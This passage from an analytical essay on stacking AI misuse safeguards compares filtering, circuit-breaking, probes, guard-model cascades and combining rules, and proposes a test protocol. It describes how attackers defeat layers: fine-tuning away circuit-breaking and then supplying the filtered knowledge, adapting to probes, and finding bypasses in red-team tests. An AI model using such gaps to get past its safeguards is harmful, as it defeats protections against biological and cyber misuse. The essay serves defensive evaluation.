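Layers can also differ in how they prevent harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two layers on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The first was to filter texts related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the model never learned the material. The second was circuit-breaking, which changes a trained model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations.

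| Threat | Filtered data | Circuit-breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on related biology texts | resists | much weaker | resists |
| Relevant text supplied in the prompt | fails | resists | resists |
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | helps | helps more | resists |
| Direct manipulation of the activations | helps | helps | helps most |
| Further training plus supplied text | fails | fails | fails |

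The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, even when that training used harmless encyclopedia articles. But a filtered model could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and circuit-breaking largely prevented that.

The combination therefore covers more threats than either layer alone, but the layers mostly don't back each other up. Only filtering holds up well against further training, while only circuit-breaking works against supplied text. An attacker can therefore remove circuit-breaking with further training and then supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out. The two layers resemble the biology and hacking specialists in the first section, except that here one attacker can exploit both gaps at once. The layers seem to reinforce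 each other only where each already helps, as with direct manipulation of the activations.

This weakness matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can restrict further training, so circuit-breaking may last longer.

### Whether different evidence is enough

These results suggest that layers that use different evidence share fewer misses than layers that differ only in their weights. The handwritten rules also support this, since they caught more of the model judges' misses than another judge did. Two studies that combined detectors of a single kind support it too. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) built harm detectors on the internal representations of four language models. The best combination had an F1 score of 87.7%, only one point above the best single detector, although pairs from different model families tended to do better than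 pairs from the same family. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used panels of language models from different families to look for false statements, and no panel beat the best single model on any measure.

But adding a layer that uses different evidence helps only if that layer can recognise harm from it. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. One pair combined two very different methods, a probe and a system prompt that encourages refusal. Attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the probe alone. Most of these safeguards stopped almost nothing once an attacker had adapted to them, so there was little protection to combine.

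A low correlation between layers can simply reflect weakness, as with the layer in the first section that flagged requests at random. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 language models checking code for hidden sabotage and found that weak models disagreed largely because each was wrong in different places. The level of agreement between two models barely predicted how much the pair improved on its better member.

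Suppose layer A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and a developer is choosing a partner from three candidates.

| Candidate | Misses alone | Misses shared with A | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guard model | 100 | 60 | 0.56 |
| Coin flip | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Probe | 120 | 20 | 0.08 |

The coin flip has the lowest correlation and shares fewer misses with A than the guard model does, but it is useless if A fails, and it blocks half of all harmless requests. The developer should therefore look for a layer that has a low miss rate on its own, at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and that also shares few misses with A. Of the candidates, only the probe does well on both counts.

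The pair should also beat its best member when both block the same share of harmless requests. In a stack that blocks on any alarm, a new layer can never increase the misses on a fixed set of requests, so almost any layer will seem to help. If A and the probe each block 1% of harmless requests, and mostly different ones, the stack blocks about 2%. It should therefore be compared with A alone at a lower threshold, where A also blocks 2%. If A then misses 70 harmful requests, adding the probe reduces the misses from 70 to 20, not from 100 to 20. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison meets this condition because all their systems had the same refusal rate.

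None of these studies varies only the evidence that the detectors read. A cleaner experiment would train two pairs of detectors from the same base model on the same labelled examples, with equal miss rates. In the first pair, both detectors would read the text and differ only in their starting weights. In the second pair, one detector would read the text and the other would read activations. If the second pair had fewer shared misses, the difference in evidence would be the likely reason.

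### Adding a mild diversity term

A developer can also combine the two approaches by giving layers different evidence and adding a small reward for covering each other's misses. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) proposes a general version of this reward for classifiers, in which each network keeps its own classification loss and an extra term rewards differences between the networks' outputs. The networks share their early layers to save computation. This would be a poor choice for safeguards because a fault in the shared part could disable all of them.

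The extra term doesn't have to reward disagreement everywhere. Let a and b be the probabilities that layers A and B miss a particular harmful request. The developer could train on:

A's own loss + B's own loss + λ × a × b

The last term is large only when both layers are likely to miss the request. Unlike negative correlation learning, it never rewards a layer for getting something wrong. With the usual log loss, b is corrected with strength 1/(1 − b) + λa. If b = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, this strength is about 2.0 when A almost always catches the request and 2.45 when A misses it nine times in ten. B therefore keeps learning to catch what A already catches, but learns about a fifth faster from the requests A tends to miss. On harmless requests, each layer would have only its own loss.

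A may miss very few of the requests it trained on, so the developer would need to estimate *a* with a copy of A that hadn't seen those requests. Otherwise, B would get little information about A's real weaknesses. The extra term also can't help B catch a request if B's evidence contains no sign of the harm.

No published study seems to have tried this loss on a safeguard stack, and the evidence from ensembles is mixed. An intermediate weight on the joint loss gave the best results for some small image classifiers. But when Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier diversity methods, they found significant gains only for small networks or when the methods had extra training data. A general reward for disagreement could harm probes as it harmed the large classifiers, even though probes are small. A probe reads the activations of a very large model, so it may already be right and confident on most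 requests.

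## How the combining rule creates or removes backup

If the stack blocks a request only when both layers flag it, a miss by either one lets the request through. The layers then don't back each other up, even if each is accurate and they miss different requests. The combining rule can therefore undo what training achieved for the separate layers.

### Veto and cascade

Under a veto, any layer can block a request. In a cascade, the second layer receives only the requests that the first has flagged. In the simplest version, the stack blocks a request only if both layers flag it.

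Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. With a veto, either detector can block a request, so a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. This happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time, so the stack catches 99% of harmful requests. It also wrongly blocks 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of harmless ones. In a cascade, a request is blocked only if both detectors flag it, so the stack catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmless ones.

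The rules also differ in what happens when a detector breaks. It can go silent and flag nothing, or get stuck and flag everything.

| Rule | Harm caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harm caught if one detector goes silent | Harmless requests blocked if one flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Veto | 99% | 1.99% | 90% | 100% |
| Cascade | 81% | 0.01% | 0% | 1% |

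A cascade provides backup only against false alarms. Developers have good reason to want that, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the veto catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks almost 20,000 harmless requests, while the cascade catches 81 and wrongly blocks about 100.

A looser first stage recovers much of the difference. Its flags only send requests on for a second check, so many more of them can be wrong. If it catches 99% of harm, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%. Even if it flags 10% of harmless requests, the cascade wrongly blocks only 0.1%. But even a perfect first stage couldn't raise the cascade's catch rate above 90%, because the second stage would still miss 10% of harm.

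A cascade also makes it worse, rather than better, for layers to miss different requests. Layers A and B from the first section each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 40 of those misses are the same. With a veto they stop 960 requests, but in a cascade they stop only the 840 that both catch. If they missed exactly the same 100, the cascade would stop 900. The biology and hacking specialists stop every harmful request under a veto but none in a cascade. A developer who has worked to make two layers miss different requests therefore needs a rule that lets either layer block a request.

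### Averaging, and a fairer comparison

The veto's 99% and the cascade's 81% aren't quite comparable, since the veto blocks 199 times as many harmless requests. It is fairer to compare the rules when each blocks 1% of harmless requests, but this requires an assumption about the detectors' scores. Suppose each detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful requests, far enough apart that the detector alone catches 90% of the harmful ones. The comparison can then include a third rule, averaging, which blocks a request if the mean of the two scores is high enough. In the last column, the broken detector gives every request the typical score of a harmless one.

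| Rule, with 1% of harmless requests blocked | Harm caught | Harm caught if one detector goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 0% |
| Veto | 97.7% | 84.9% |
| Both must flag | 98.0% | 0% |
| Average of the scores | 99.7% | 62.5% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a request now does slightly better than the veto, because each detector can flag 10% of harmless requests and so catches 99% of the harm. Averaging does best because it uses the detectors' confidence, so two moderately high scores can be enough to block a request. But when one detector stops detecting harm, its low score pulls the average down, and the stack misses more than a third of the harm.

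Real detectors miss some of the same things, so the gains in practice would be smaller. All three rules catch about the same share while both detectors work, so a developer who measures only that can't tell which stack has backup. A developer who notices that one detector has failed can switch to the other at its solo threshold, which restores 90% under any of the rules.

### Anthropic's production cascade

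The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production mixes a cascade with averaging. A probe on the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score

Below the threshold, the probe alone determines the outcome. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reached the guard model and 500 would have ended in a refusal. The guard model provided no protection for the other 945,000 because it never received them.

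Suppose, for illustration, that the probe escalates any exchange it scores above −3 to the guard model, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives −2, leaning towards harmless, the guard model can still block the exchange with a score above about 2.4. If the probe gives +2, the guard model can clear the exchange with a score below about −2.4. Each layer can therefore correct the other on escalated traffic. If the probe gives −4, the exchange isn't escalated and goes through, whatever the guard model would have scored it.

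The 90% ceiling of the simple cascade doesn't apply here, because a high probe score can outweigh a guard model's failure to detect the harm. The first stage still imposes a ceiling, though it seems high on stored attacks. A similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through only about 1.4% of stored attacks when set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and a threshold loose enough to escalate 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer. But stored attacks aren't adapted to the probe, and one probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested caught nothing once an attacker had adapted to it.

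Paid testers attacked the whole production system for about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 queries, or 0.5 per 100,000. An earlier cascade of two text classifiers had five in 569,000, or 0.9 per 100,000. With so few cases, the newer system would do at least this well about half the time even if the two were equally vulnerable, so the difference is weak evidence that it is safer. Still, the result suggests that using a low-compute probe as the first stage didn't noticeably weaken the system.

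### Google's rule gives each request one judge

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score in their experiments with Gemini. The stack allows requests that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one. For requests in between, a language model decides, and the probe's score has no further effect.

Exactly one layer therefore decides each request. The language model can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, whether they are misses or false alarms, and the probe can't correct the language model. The combination did better than either layer alone because it sent each request to the layer more likely to judge it correctly, not because one layer caught the other's misses. The researchers also found that the error rose again if the probe passed on too many requests, though the margins of error were wide.

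This design costs about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything. It also provides some protection if the language model goes offline, because the probe still blocks the clearest cases. But if the probe fails silently, nothing reaches the language model.

The thresholds also depend on how the developer weighs false alarms against misses. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, which favours letting doubtful requests through. A developer guarding against biological weapons might choose the opposite weighting and send far more requests to the second layer.

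### Which layers developers test alone

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. The hacking safeguards follow the production cascade. A probe escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the traffic is blocked. The probe looks for a topic, which is probably easier to recognise than an attack. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage also looks for a topic.

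For OpenAI, the clearest evidence comes from SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological misuse. SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's current flagship model with full safeguards, with the system-level biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

| Safeguards | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's production cascade | probe and text classifiers, on stored attacks | the whole system, by paid testers |
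| Claude Fable 5.1 | the model without production safeguards | probe and classifier for hacking, by automated and human attackers |
| Google's probes for Gemini | each probe and each language model | a probe with a language model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by SecureBio | the model with its biology classifiers off | the model with full safeguards |

Developers publish solo results for some layers, most often the model's own refusals, but Anthropic's card reports only a combined score for the hacking probe and classifier. The classifiers caught every harmful example in one test, but that result doesn't show how many the second classifier would catch if the probe stopped working.

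### Whether refusals weaken once classifiers are in place

A developer with good classifiers has some reason to relax refusal training. Mistaken refusals annoy users, and a classifier is easier to update than a large model. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, so that 1% get past both. If the developer relaxes the refusals until they miss 50%, 5% get past both. In a test of 100 harmful requests, the expected number of misses rises from one to five, a difference the developer could easily attribute to chance. If the classifier then fails, 50% of harmful requests succeed, instead of the 10% that would have succeeded with the original refusal training.

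SecureBio found a drop of this kind when it tested models with the classifiers off. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused requests in its benchmark on evading biological screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only all the safeguards together would have missed the drop. It isn't clear from this result whether OpenAI relaxed the refusals on purpose, lost them by accident, or supplied a variant with unfinished settings.

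The results for Claude Fable 5.1 are milder. Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards, once with no system prompt and once with the system prompt from its consumer site.

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% |

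Without the system prompt, the newer model gave harmful answers about 1.7 times as often as the older one, but adding the prompt removed almost the entire difference. Here too, a developer who tested only with the prompt would not have noticed it.

Anthropic probably didn't deliberately rely on the classifiers to compensate for this. It compared the model with Claude Opus 5 and traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic also made its grading strict on purpose. Fable's extra classifiers cover biology and hacking, so they wouldn't make up for weaker refusals about drugs. But longer conversations about biological weapons, which the classifiers do cover, went somewhat worse than with Mythos 5.

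In some areas, Anthropic probably never meant the model's own refusals to serve as a backup. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards. Vetted biologists and security researchers use the same underlying model under the name Mythos, so Anthropic can't train it to refuse everything that Fable's classifiers block. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for already repaired browser flaws in 245 of 250 attempts. It still refused openly malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

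Trained refusals and classifiers can therefore both stop an openly malicious request, but Fable seems to depend largely on its classifiers when a request could be used equally well for attack or defence. This may be a sensible way to serve both groups of users, but it leaves little backup if the classifiers miss such a request.

This shows that refusals can weaken while the protected system's results stay the same, but it doesn't establish that any developer weakened refusals because it had classifiers.

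### The case against adding layers

One objection to stacking is that a developer could spend the effort a second layer requires on improving the first. If that effort would halve layer A's miss rate from 10% to 5%, adding layer B is better only if B catches more than half of what A misses. By Yang's counts, a second AI judge catches almost exactly half of the first judge's misses, so the two options are about equally good. Handwritten rules catch nearly nine tenths of those misses, so they are clearly worth adding, at least when no one is trying to evade the rules.

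Computing power is a weaker objection. Anthropic's production system needs 3.5% of the computing power of its old pair of input and output classifiers. Some of that saving comes from improved software and newer models rather than the cascade, but a probe adds almost no computation because the protected model has already computed the activations.

False refusals are more serious because they add up when any layer can veto a request. Ten independent layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together block 9.6% of them, and the seven-safeguard stack described earlier refused most harmless prompts. Users' complaints can then push a developer to loosen a layer after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as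 virology.

Averaging reduces this problem, and so does a less restrictive response to a flag. On most interfaces, requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user with a harmless question usually still gets an answer. This works only if the older model is safe enough to answer requests that the newer one isn't allowed to answer.

The most troubling objection to extra layers is that they create false confidence. A developer who multiplies miss rates may believe that one request in 10,000 gets through when the true figure is one in 50, and so may release a more dangerous model. A capable attacker may also defeat several weak layers with little more effort than one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, six further safeguards made no meaningful difference to what got past the guard model. Extra layers also add software that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues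 found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could make even good classifiers ineffective.

No single safeguard is reliable enough to stand alone, but that doesn't justify any particular extra layer. Developers can measure what each layer adds and remove those that add only false alarms. They can also add layers of a different kind, such as sandboxing, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A sandbox limits what a model can reach even if nothing has detected harmful behaviour, so it is less likely to fail in the same cases as a classifier.

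### A test protocol for backup

The evidence supports a protocol with four parts. The first is to test each layer alone, using the same set of harmful and harmless requests for every layer and none that were used in training or tuning. The developer should run each layer at the threshold it has in the stack and again at one suited to working alone, and should also run the model with no safeguards for comparison. Recording the verdict on every request, not just the totals, lets the developer count how many requests of each harm type were missed by more than one layer.

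Next, the developer removes each layer in turn and compares the result with a preset limit, such as a miss rate of at most 10% with any one layer gone. For a three-layer stack, these runs, the solo tests, the full stack and the unprotected model cover all eight combinations. The removals should imitate real faults. A failed probe might return no score, a harmless-looking score or a constant alarm, and the combining rule may handle each differently.

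The next stage of a cascade can take over from the first only if it is accurate enough and has enough computers to handle all the traffic. If Anthropic's production probe failed and engineers sent all traffic to the guard model, that model would receive about 18 times its normal load.

The third part is an attack on the assembled stack, running the same software that will be used in production. Replaying stored requests can't replace this attack, because attackers adapt and layers can change one another's inputs. The test also has to be large, because even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

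Finally, the developer repeats all three parts after changing any layer, threshold or combining rule. Retraining the protected model counts as a change to every probe that reads its activations and every guard model that learned from its refusals. Such changes come quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a reported bypass. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the company's figure that the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. The looser biology safeguards followed in August and a new model in September, so a developer following this protocol would have run the full set of tests three times in one summer.
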